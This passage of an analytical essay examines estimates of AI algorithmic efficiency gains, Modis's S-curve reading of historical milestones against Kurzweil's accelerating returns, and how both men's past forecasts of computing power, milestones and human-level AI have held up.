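Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so these gains also overlap.

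This is one of the few estimates from controlled experiments, but it probably understates progress at the leading laboratories. The models were small, the methods were all public, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. The estimate also leaves out synthetic data, which developers generate with other models.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 released models to separate progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular developers and models. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 on a test called MMLU-Pro and by a factor of 11 on a mathematics test. The MMLU-Pro reduction is about 3.5 times a year, measured between the midpoints of the study's two periods.

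The same data can produce far larger estimates. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer to reach a low fixed score needed 50 times less computation. Including small developers raises the factor to nearly 8,000. An estimate based on the record-holder reflects every unusually efficient model, including any trained on the output of a larger one. The total usually excludes the computation used to train the larger model.

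### Current estimates

Epoch AI lists several other estimates from 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one capability score and then estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed score fell. The others are by Aaron Scher, and by Whitfill and two colleagues.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
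| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, small models | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 2.1× | Depends on scale and baseline |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | About 3.5× | None for the yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
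| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Scher's is an 80% interval around an overall judgement, for example, while the 2025 range from Ho's team covers different families of models. Two other methods in that team's paper gave central estimates of 10 and 20 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, summarises the published estimates as 3 to 60 times a year.

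Most of these figures mainly cover pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further, for instance to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the computation, but there is too little public data to work out a yearly trend.

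Ho's own best guess, including this later training, is about a 10-fold improvement a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, the computation needed for a fixed capability would halve every 3.6 months. The interval corresponds to halving times between about two months and a year.

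## Why does Modis see an S-curve in the same history?

Software has existed for less than a century, which is a short period in which to look for a limit to growth. Modis instead measures the spacing of major turning points since the Big Bang and concludes that change was fastest around 1990. Kurzweil used the same turning points in *The Singularity Is Near* to argue that change keeps accelerating, so he and Modis disagree less about the data than about which curve fits them.

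### From turning points to numbers

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combined 13 lists of major events, including Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and one of Modis's own. Together the lists held 302 dates, which fell into clusters. Modis took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical milestone", which gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

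He had no direct way to measure how much complexity each milestone added, so he started from a definition:

importance = complexity added × years until the next milestone

The idea is that a turning point matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer. Modis then assumes that all canonical milestones are equally important. If I is their shared importance and ΔT is the wait until the next one,

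complexity added = I / ΔT

For example, he dates modern physics, radio, the car and the aeroplane to 1900, and the next cluster (nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor) to 1950. With I set to 1, the 1900 milestone added 1/50, or 0.020 units of complexity. The industrial revolution, which he dates to 1777, came 123 years before the next milestone and so added only 0.008.

A milestone's "complexity" in this sense is one divided by the time until the next milestone. It has little to do with counting parts or branches.

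Modis assumes that the milestones are equally important. He argues that if a list contains only the greatest milestones, they will differ little compared with their average, and he cites Pareto's rule that 20% of events account for 80% of the effect. But in a Pareto distribution the top fifth is just as unequal as the whole, so keeping only the greatest events doesn't make them alike. In his 2026 paper, Modis calls the assumption a simplification but still defends it on the grounds that every milestone on the list reshaped later human development.

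Modis's scores also depend on how he groups events. If the atomic bomb (1945) and the structure of DNA (1953) were separate milestones, the bomb would score 1/8, more than five times the 1/45 he gives the whole cluster. He also says that when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs, which is hard to reconcile with treating a cluster of three great discoveries as equal to any other milestone.

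### Two curves through the milestones

Modis plots the complexity added against the milestone's number, from 1 to 28, because on an ordinary time axis the recent milestones would be squeezed together. He then fits two curves. In the exponential one, each milestone adds a fixed percentage more than the last. In the logistic one, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the additions follow its slope, which is shaped like a bell:

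complexity added = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) · (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here x is the milestone's number, M is the ceiling on total complexity, α sets the steepness and x₀ is the inflection point. The best fit has x₀ = 27.89, which is 89% of the way from milestone 27 (1950) to milestone 28 (1995) and puts the fastest change in 1990.

Turning the fitted values back into waiting times shows where the two curves differ:

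| Milestone | Date | Actual wait for the next | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | 316 years | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial revolution | 1777 | 123 years | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics, cars, radio | 1900 | 50 years | 61 | 62 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1950 | 45 years | 29 | 42 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Unknown in 2002 | 13 | 38 |

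Modis compared the fits by chi-square, which divides each miss by its expected error, squares the results and adds them up, so a lower score is better. The logistic curve scored 20.2 and the exponential 28.3. He reports these as confidence levels of 70% and 30%. If the logistic curve were right, chance errors would produce a fit at least this bad 70% of the time, and for the exponential the figure is 30%. These aren't the probabilities that each curve is right. By this standard, both curves are acceptable.

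The gap of 8.1 between the scores would still favour the logistic curve quite strongly if the expected errors were reliable. But Modis "arbitrarily" used the average error for clusters with only one entry, which include the most recent ones. He also warns that his figures leave out errors from disputed dates and from the assumption of equal importance.

Much of the case for a bend rests on the 45-year wait after 1950. Modis acknowledges in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) that the two curves fit about equally well except at this last point. That point would lie on the exponential curve if the mid-century cluster were 1.6 times as important as a typical milestone. He also had the fewest independent sources for this period. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis added his own partly to fill the gap.

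A reviewer pointed Modis to a separate list of 13 evolutionary transitions by Richard Coren. The logistic curve fitted those well too, but with a midpoint around 1860. Modis called the agreement exceptionally good for such a short list, but conceded that it must be partly luck. If 1860 were the right date, the rate of change would have been falling throughout the twentieth century.

### AI at the top of the curve

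Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise with 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. He took the 128 dates mainly from Sagan, Boyer, a list he had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones he got from ChatGPT and then checked. He counts AI as the latest milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his logistic curve had suggested.

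The old curve had implied a wait of 38 years after 1995, but the actual wait was 28. The shorter wait raised the Internet's complexity score to 36% above the expected value, even though the Internet itself had not changed.

The peak moved as well, putting the new inflection point at milestone 13.75, three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or about 2016. The ceiling on total complexity rose 41%, from 0.1375 to 0.1945. Some of this comes from revised dates, but the shift resembles the problem that Sandberg and colleagues described, in which the estimated inflection point tends to stay close to the date of the estimate.

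The milestones still show no slowdown. In the 2025 list, the gaps between them since the industrial revolution shrink from 127 years to 55, 44 and then 28. The slowdown appears only in Modis's extrapolation, which puts the next milestone in 2050–2052, about 28 years after AI, and the one after that roughly 35 to 40 years later.

In his 2026 paper, Modis is more cautious about the method and calls it a heuristic rather than a precise measure. He also suggests that population growth could help explain a slowdown. On his fitted curve, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, and his complexity curve follows 23 to 25 years later, about the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. Fewer new people could mean fewer new ideas. But any two curves with a single peak are some number of years apart, and Modis accepts that the match doesn't prove causation.

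### Complexity and entropy

Modis has a more theoretical argument for a peak, based on entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. When cream sits on top of coffee, the cup is orderly and easy to describe. Once the two have mixed completely, disorder is at its maximum, but the cup is easy to describe again. The complicated swirls come in between. Modis proposes that complexity C is the rate at which entropy S grows:

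C = dS/dt

If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity then follows a bell curve that peaks at the inflection point.

Modis later changed what he meant by "complexity." In 2002, he described total complexity as following the S-curve, with only the additions to it peaking around 1990, so the world would keep getting more complex, but more slowly. In the later papers, he calls the additions themselves complexity, so the same calculation leads to the much more dramatic-sounding conclusion that complexity will fall.

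The equation also doesn't produce the S-curve Modis fits. If complexity is I/ΔT for the ΔT years between two milestones, entropy grows by I/ΔT × ΔT = I in that time. Entropy therefore rises by the same amount from each milestone to the next, with no ceiling. Modis gets an S-curve by adding up the complexity scores without multiplying them by the years between milestones.

Even the coffee cup is an imperfect analogy, because it is a closed system, while the Earth receives energy from the sun. Modis acknowledges that his milestones describe an open system and that the equation doesn't hold in all cases. At best, we can infer from the argument that complexity could peak at some point, but not when.

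### Do people just remember recent events better?

Modis raised this objection himself in his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. If people forget distant events, the list will cluster near the present even if the real rate of change was constant.

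Modis's 2002 list has the pattern that fading memory would produce. The gap between each milestone and the next is between 35% and 90% of the time from the earlier milestone to the year 2000, whether that milestone is the Big Bang or the transistor. Real acceleration could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove bias. But Modis also sorted the dates into intervals that lengthen with age, choosing them so that each would contain one cluster, which built some of the pattern into the list.

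Modis replied in 2025 that people are unlikely to forget the greatest events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, too short a time for people to have forgotten a great one. This reduces the problem of forgotten events, but people can still overrate recent ones. Relying mostly on six milestones also means that a few points largely determine a curve with three adjustable numbers.

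Old lists of great inventions would be a better test. If the events on lists from 1900 also cluster near 1900, and include some that nobody would choose now, then people's better memory of recent events probably explains much of the acceleration.

### Extending Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil plotted milestones from several sources, including Modis's, on graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes. The horizontal axis showed how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis showed the time until the next one. The points fell close to a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that one of these charts stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended it to the previous month in *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly. By the extended line, major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart.

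On such a line, the gap between one milestone and the next is roughly a fixed fraction of how long ago the first one happened. If the fraction is half, a milestone from 1,000 years ago was followed by another 500 years later, while one from two weeks ago was followed by another after only a week. According to an essay in Veneer Magazine, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in the 1700s and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

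Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that only a straight line on a plot with a linear time axis may be extended, and then only if nothing will stop the growth. He meant his log-log charts to show only that change had accelerated in the past. He is right that such a chart can't forecast anything, because a logarithmic scale of "years ago" never reaches the present or the future. For the same reason, it can't support a forecast of exponential growth.

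Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term trends in history, then asked which formula fits the milestones on an ordinary time axis. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that it was a hyperbola:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The fit had an R² of 0.999 and was much better than that of an exponential, which is how Kurzweil described the pattern. But the R² is less impressive than it looks, because the milestones run from ten billion years ago to 50 years ago. Over such a huge range, almost any list in which each wait is about half the remaining time will have an R² close to 1.

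Modis's own "exponential" is nearly the same hyperbola. It is exponential per milestone rather than per year, with each wait 0.47 times the last. The waits after 1995 are 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 25 years. In general, if each wait is r times the one before, a wait of g leaves g/(1 − r) years until the formula reaches infinity. Therefore

1/g = [1/(1 − r)] / (years left)

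With r = 0.47, the numerator of this fraction is 1.89, close to Korotayev's 2.054, and the formula reaches infinity around 2020. So the exponential fit that Modis rejects for his milestones is a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Rejecting it isn't evidence against a steady doubling of computer performance, which never becomes infinite.

Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis chose and dated his milestones. He took the pattern seriously only after he analysed a second list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had used entirely different sources. Panov's list gave almost the same formula, which reaches infinity in 2027. This agreement makes it less likely that Modis's choices alone produced the curve. But Modis and Panov were both looking back from around 2000, so the tendency to remember older events less well would have affected both lists in the same way.

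Korotayev expects the overall rate of change to slow down, as world population growth did, so he doesn't predict infinite progress. This puts him close to Modis, but he infers the slowdown from the comparison with population, since his formula has no ceiling. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) also describes an early cosmic phase, lasting a few billion years, in which development slowed down. That is hard to reconcile with Modis's original hypothesis that one law has operated since the Big Bang.

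### R² and the "knee"

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accuses Kurzweil of neglecting scientific rigour, including precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty. He complains, for example, that Kurzweil treats a high R² as proof of exponential growth. His counterexample is a pair of straight lines, one nearly vertical and one nearly horizontal, which are perfectly correlated even though neither describes the other well.

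Modis's main evidence is the output of the US economy, which Kurzweil had shown as an exponential. A logistic curve fit the data better, with a chi-square of 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential, even though the exponential's R² was close to 1. The comparison supports his point about R². It is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because a curve that fits within the expected errors should have a chi-square close to the number of data points, and both scores look far too high for a series covering less than a century.

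The warning about R² applies to Modis too. In his 2025 and 2026 papers, he judges the logistic fit by its R² of 0.98 or 0.985 and a check for systematic bias, but gives no exponential fit for comparison. He was more careful in Modis (2007), where he recalls telling Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of S-curve forecasting, that anything that grows will fit a logistic curve. Marchetti agreed, but Modis thought that establishing a natural law required "a little more than that".

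Modis's second argument redefines the apparent "knee" of an exponential as the moment when growth starts to have a very serious impact on society. He argues that this can't happen below about 10% of the ceiling, and compares growth at that stage to a seedling under a tenth of its final height, which rabbits can still eat. It also can't happen much above 13%, because the curve has already bent visibly away from an exponential by then. If computing is at its knee today, only a seven- to tenfold rise remains before it reaches the ceiling.

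He supports this with three cases. US oil production was at 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport. World population was at 8% of its ceiling in 1850, and the number of transistors on a chip was at about 12.5% when he wrote. These cases widen the range to as much as fourteenfold, but Modis chose the date of the knee in each one.

The transistor figures also contradict his lower limit. He assumed a ceiling of eight times the 2012 level. At one doubling every two years, chips in 1992 had about a thousandth as many transistors as in 2012, or roughly 0.01% of that ceiling. Yet personal computers had already changed office work by then. A technology can transform society long before it reaches 10% of its potential, so its present impact doesn't show how much growth is left.

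### One large S-curve or an endless series?

In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil complained that Modis was attacking a claim he had never made, since his cascade argument already allowed for S-curves. He also objected to Modis's measures, because the number of Internet users obviously has a limit and the number of transistors on a chip reflects only one technology. He argued that the right measure was calculations per second per constant dollar, which he said had "not shown any slow down" and could still improve trillions-fold.

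Kurzweil was right that a ceiling on transistor counts or car accidents doesn't imply a ceiling on computing power. He was less fair in dismissing economic output as irrelevant, since his own book contains a graph of it growing exponentially.

Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but he thinks the series itself traces a larger S-curve. His examples include the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four phases, and Italian railways, which spread in three waves. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he adds that periods of slow growth separate the curves. In the 2012 chapter, he estimates that these periods last about as long as the periods of rapid growth.

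A yearly record of computing power per dollar offers one way to test the two views. It should flatten for years whenever one technology replaces another if Modis is right, and stay fairly straight if Kurzweil is. Kurzweil's century of hardware data, which spans five technologies, supports him on this point, but it can't show whether the whole series will eventually level off.

Modis reads shorter product lives as a sign that a technology is nearing its limit. If new models replace old ones about three times as often as they used to, he estimates that the technology is 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would see the same turnover as acceleration. To decide between them, we need to know how much each new generation adds. Under Modis's larger curve, later generations add less and less, while under Kurzweil's law, each one multiplies performance by at least as much per year as the last.

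For civilisation as a whole, this test could use economic output, which is at least measured on a ratio scale, although its ancient values are rough estimates. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted two million years of world output with successive periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another, much faster period could begin within a century, whereas Modis expects a slowdown over the same century, based on his milestones.

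## How have Kurzweil's and Modis's forecasts turned out?

Enough of the dates in Kurzweil's and Modis's forecasts have passed to check them. Volunteer judges found 30% to 42% of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions at least mostly true, while Kurzweil scored his own ten-year predictions at 86%. The judges found 24% of his twenty-year predictions at least mostly true. His curve for computing power per dollar was on target in 2009 but about 80 times too high by 2023. Modis expected no burst of great milestones before 2018 and says there wasn't one, but that depends on his own judgment of what counts as a milestone.

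### What it takes to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if its wording and date were fixed in advance. Scoring also requires a tolerance, meaning how large a miss still counts as a success, and a judge with no stake in the result. The score should then be compared with a baseline, because some predictions are so easy that almost anyone would get them right. For example, Dan Luu, a software engineer who scored several forecasters' records in 2022, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who have made bad ones.

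On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. A year later, he began scoring them annually, starting with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). The predictions and their dates are public, but Brooks scores them himself.

Deciding how much error to allow in a forecast is especially hard for exponential trends. Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion calculations per second) by 2009, when IBM's Roadrunner ran at a little over one. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil called it "essentially correct", because IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine that would start running in 2012. The same error can be described as three years late or more than ten times too high, and which description seems fairer depends on whether someone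 needed to know when such a machine would arrive or how much computing power would be available in 2009.

### Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers' marks

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted what life would be like in 2009. In January 2010, the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of its predictions that seemed to be wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that there were 108 predictions and that 89 were "entirely correct". He called another 13 "essentially correct", 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong.

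That October, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the book's predictions one by one in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. By then he counted 147 predictions, of which he rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies forecasts about AI, took 172 predictions from the same book for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He first marked ten chosen at random and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one that he couldn't classify. He then recruited nine volunteers, who marked predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group did the same on Youtopia, a website that awards points for good deeds.

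Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019. He split them into 105 statements and sent them to volunteers in random order, according to his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

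| Judge | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers had less at stake than Kurzweil, but some may not have known about niche products that already existed. One reader of the 2009 results suggested separating ignorance from real disagreement by showing the judges Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many marks changed. The 2019 judges also disagreed with one another. Their marks for a typical prediction had a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale, where an even split between "true" and "false" would give two.

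They agreed perfectly on only five predictions, all false. These were about virtual reality, including three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

Kurzweil's predictions did worse for 2019 than for 2009, as one would expect if he overestimated growth rates, since such an error compounds. But the two assessments used different predictions and different judges. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) argues that Kurzweil was right about the direction but too optimistic about the pace, because many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. That is plausible, but Armstrong's volunteers didn't reassess the 2009 predictions.

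Kurzweil's record on software may be better than his overall score. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. For example, carbon nanotube computer chips were not close to arriving by 2020, but speech transcription and spoken translation had recently become usable, and neural networks were in wide use. This is one reader's impression, since nobody scored the two groups separately.

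### Loose wording and easy predictions

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "commonly". Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets, clipped music players to their sleeves and bought jackets with hidden compartments for gadgets. Someone who doesn't count a phone in a pocket as embedded in clothing would mark it false.

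Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used". He marked this correct too, pointing to image sensors and some other components. IEEE Spectrum called such chips a niche product and cited a forecast that even in 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. The two sides mostly agreed about which chips existed, so they would have had much less to argue about if Kurzweil had predicted a market share.

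Kurzweil also predicted that people would have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies". He counted nearly a dozen by including the printer on the desk, and expected the total to pass a dozen soon because a processor with several cores would count as several computers.

In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Read loosely, this prediction was already true when he made it. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of computers' work, IEEE Spectrum observed, some of his listeners already carried such devices.

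Kurzweil's score also depends on how a judge splits a prediction. He expected "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel by 2009, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. That gives Kurzweil one success out of two if the halves are counted separately, but none if they are counted as a single prediction. Requiring every part to be right can be harsh on detailed forecasts. If three independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, all three will be right only about half the time.

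Linked predictions cause a similar problem. A forecaster who is right about chip speeds can turn that into several successes by predicting faster laptops, supercomputers and software.

The best-rated prediction for 2019 was that the "human underclass" would remain an issue. Armstrong defended it as less obvious in 1999 than it looks now, but it would have come true under almost any theory of technology. He also argued that 30% was much better than chance, since these weren't yes-or-no questions. He is probably right, but nobody had calculated the success rate expected from chance. As a better baseline, one reader proposed asking non-experts in advance which of Kurzweil's predictions they agree with, then comparing their success with his.

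Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and found only 7% accurate. Luu also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so by this rough comparison Kurzweil's record looks normal for a futurist. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, which Luu attributes to deep knowledge of the field and good information from inside Amazon and Google.

### Computing power per $1,000

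Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that his graphs "are themselves predictions". This is helpful, because a number leaves less room for interpretation than "commonly". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he gives a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's forecast implies a doubling time of 13 months in 2009 and 11 months in 2023. In the appendix, he predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of a human brain's capacity.

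| Year | Kurzweil's formula | Reached | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 to 2 × 10¹² | None |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | About 80-fold |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 to 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | About 110- to 290-fold |

The 2009 figures are for a home-built PC with a powerful graphics card. Kurzweil had also predicted in 1999 that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second by 2009. He was right, but only if we count the card's peak speed, which most programs couldn't use.

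The 2023 result comes from Kurzweil's own later chart. He told Bessemer that a dollar bought 130 billion calculations per second, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The 2005 formula predicted that hardware would pass that level in 2017, so it was six years late. Between 2009 and 2023, the formula predicted an 18,000-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was roughly 100-fold.

Different ways of counting change the size of the miss but don't remove it. If Kurzweil meant 2005 dollars, inflation reduces the 80-fold gap to about 50-fold. In a discussion of *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay defending Kurzweil's curve, one reader pointed to the RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card. Its specialised circuits can perform up to 1.3 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second if half the numbers are zeros that it can skip. Even by this most generous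 count, the card is 13 times short of the curve, before adding the price of the rest of the computer.

Kurzweil has since updated the chart, and in 2024 he put the improvement since 1939 at 20 quadrillion-fold. *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his talks from 2022 to 2025, includes a newer figure of 75 quadrillion-fold for an Nvidia chip. From the same starting point, that would be about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, which is still 50 to 100 times below the curve for 2024 or 2025.

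The 2025 row of the table uses data from Epoch AI, which adjusts for the length of the numbers each chip uses. The lower figure is the average for AI chips sold at the end of the year, converted to 8-bit calculations, and the higher is for the best chip, made for Google. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), while Kurzweil's formula predicted that it would more than double every year. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as a new generation of Nvidia chips replaced the previous one.

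Growth in computing power per dollar had already slowed in the 2010s. AI Impacts found that the computing power a dollar could buy, at the lowest prices available, had risen tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century, but only every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017. This estimate covers ordinary single-precision calculations, so it excludes later gains from specialised AI chips.

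*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* applies Kurzweil's cascade argument to such short periods, and suggests that a new technology could restore the century-long trend. It projects a 1,000-fold improvement between 2023 and 2030, compared with tenfold under ordinary exponential growth. That would require a doubling every eight and a half months, while Epoch AI's rate gives one every 20 months. A former chip designer replied to the essay that successive 100-fold improvements had taken six years from 1997, then nine, then eleven. Those figures imply that the doubling time has been getting longer, not shrinking as super-exponential growth requires.

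The claim that computing's growth rate would keep rising has failed, though this doesn't show that computing has reached a ceiling. A steady exponential with a doubling time of around two years fits the period since 2009 much better, which suggests that forecasts for later years may be too early. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. At Epoch AI's recent rate, that would happen around 2040. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that in his 2024 book he still emphasises exponential growth in price-performance but avoids new numerical forecasts of it.

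Kurzweil's forecast for human lifespan did worse. In 2001, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year every year. According to Luu, life expectancy was actually rising by 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide at the time. The predicted acceleration hadn't happened by 2011, and by 2016 Kurzweil was predicting it for 2029.

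### Human-level AI by 2029

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, but he has described it in different ways. One version is that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that this would happen by 2029. Another version, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do."

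Even a forecast that a machine will "pass the Turing test" needs to define passing. In a 2008 contest that treated fooling 30% of the judges as a pass, a chatbot called Elbot fooled three out of twelve. It would have passed if it had fooled one more, although nobody thought it had human-level intelligence. The bet is a better forecast because Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on detailed rules in advance.

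Both versions were still open in December 2026, with three years to go. AI systems can now hold fluent conversations and do much of the skilled work in programming and mathematics, so the conversational version looks well within reach. The other version is much harder, since AI can't yet do everything that people do, particularly physical work. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that if a computer passed the test in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision would still be "essentially correct". He reasoned that critics such as Kapor thought he was wrong by centuries, not four years.

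He has a point, since a forecaster who said 2029 in 1999 and turned out to be a few years early would have done far better than one who said never. But success in 2029 wouldn't make the curve behind that date correct. Kurzweil expected cheap hardware to match the brain by the 2020s, and it fell far short.

AI developers made up much of the difference by spending more. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, adjusted for inflation. Spending grew 16-fold while performance per dollar grew only 2.5-fold, so the computing power bought each quarter grew about 40-fold. Kurzweil's theory allowed for rising investment, but he forecast how much computing power $1,000 would buy.

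### Modis's missing milestones

Modis fitted an exponential curve to major turning points in history, which predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. The logistic curve he prefers predicted only one, around 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis reports that none of the exponential curve's three milestones appeared and takes this to confirm that there will be no Singularity.

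The exponential fit reached infinity around 2020, so it was certain to fail, and its failure is little evidence for the logistic curve. A fairer comparison is with the simple guess that the next milestone would take 45 years, like the last one, and arrive in 2040. Events so far can't decide between that date and the logistic curve's 2033, unless AI has already provided the milestone.

Some developments also arguably qualified. In 2010, Kurzweil asked readers to imagine the world without social networks, search engines and mobile phones, and said it sounded like ancient history. A sympathetic judge could count the smartphone as the milestone for 2008, gene editing as the one for 2015, and the new language models as the one for 2018. Modis would answer that these don't compare with the Industrial Revolution, and he may be right. But he didn't set a rule in 2002 that would let someone else decide.

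The AI advances since 2022 have a stronger case for being a milestone, because they affect many kinds of work at once. Modis now counts AI as the milestone of 2023. The logistic forecast was closer to that date, since it predicted a milestone in 2033, ten years later, while the exponential forecast predicted its first in 2008, 15 years earlier.

Modis could also keep the original forecast. His update suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. If useful household robots arrive in the early 2030s, he could group them with AI, move the date and call the forecast a success. His clusters are loose enough to allow this. The one he dates to 1995 includes the sequencing of the human genome, which scientists finished in 2003.

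A neutral judge of whether AI belongs on a list of milestones would have to come from outside the debate. In 2002, Modis guarded against bias by relying mostly on lists that other people had made for other purposes. His 2025 list included milestones suggested by ChatGPT, which is not a neutral source on whether AI belongs there. Historians writing in 2050 would be better placed to judge, and they could also apply Modis's own definition of importance, under which AI can't be scored until the next milestone has happened.

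## What does the length of tasks that AI can complete measure?

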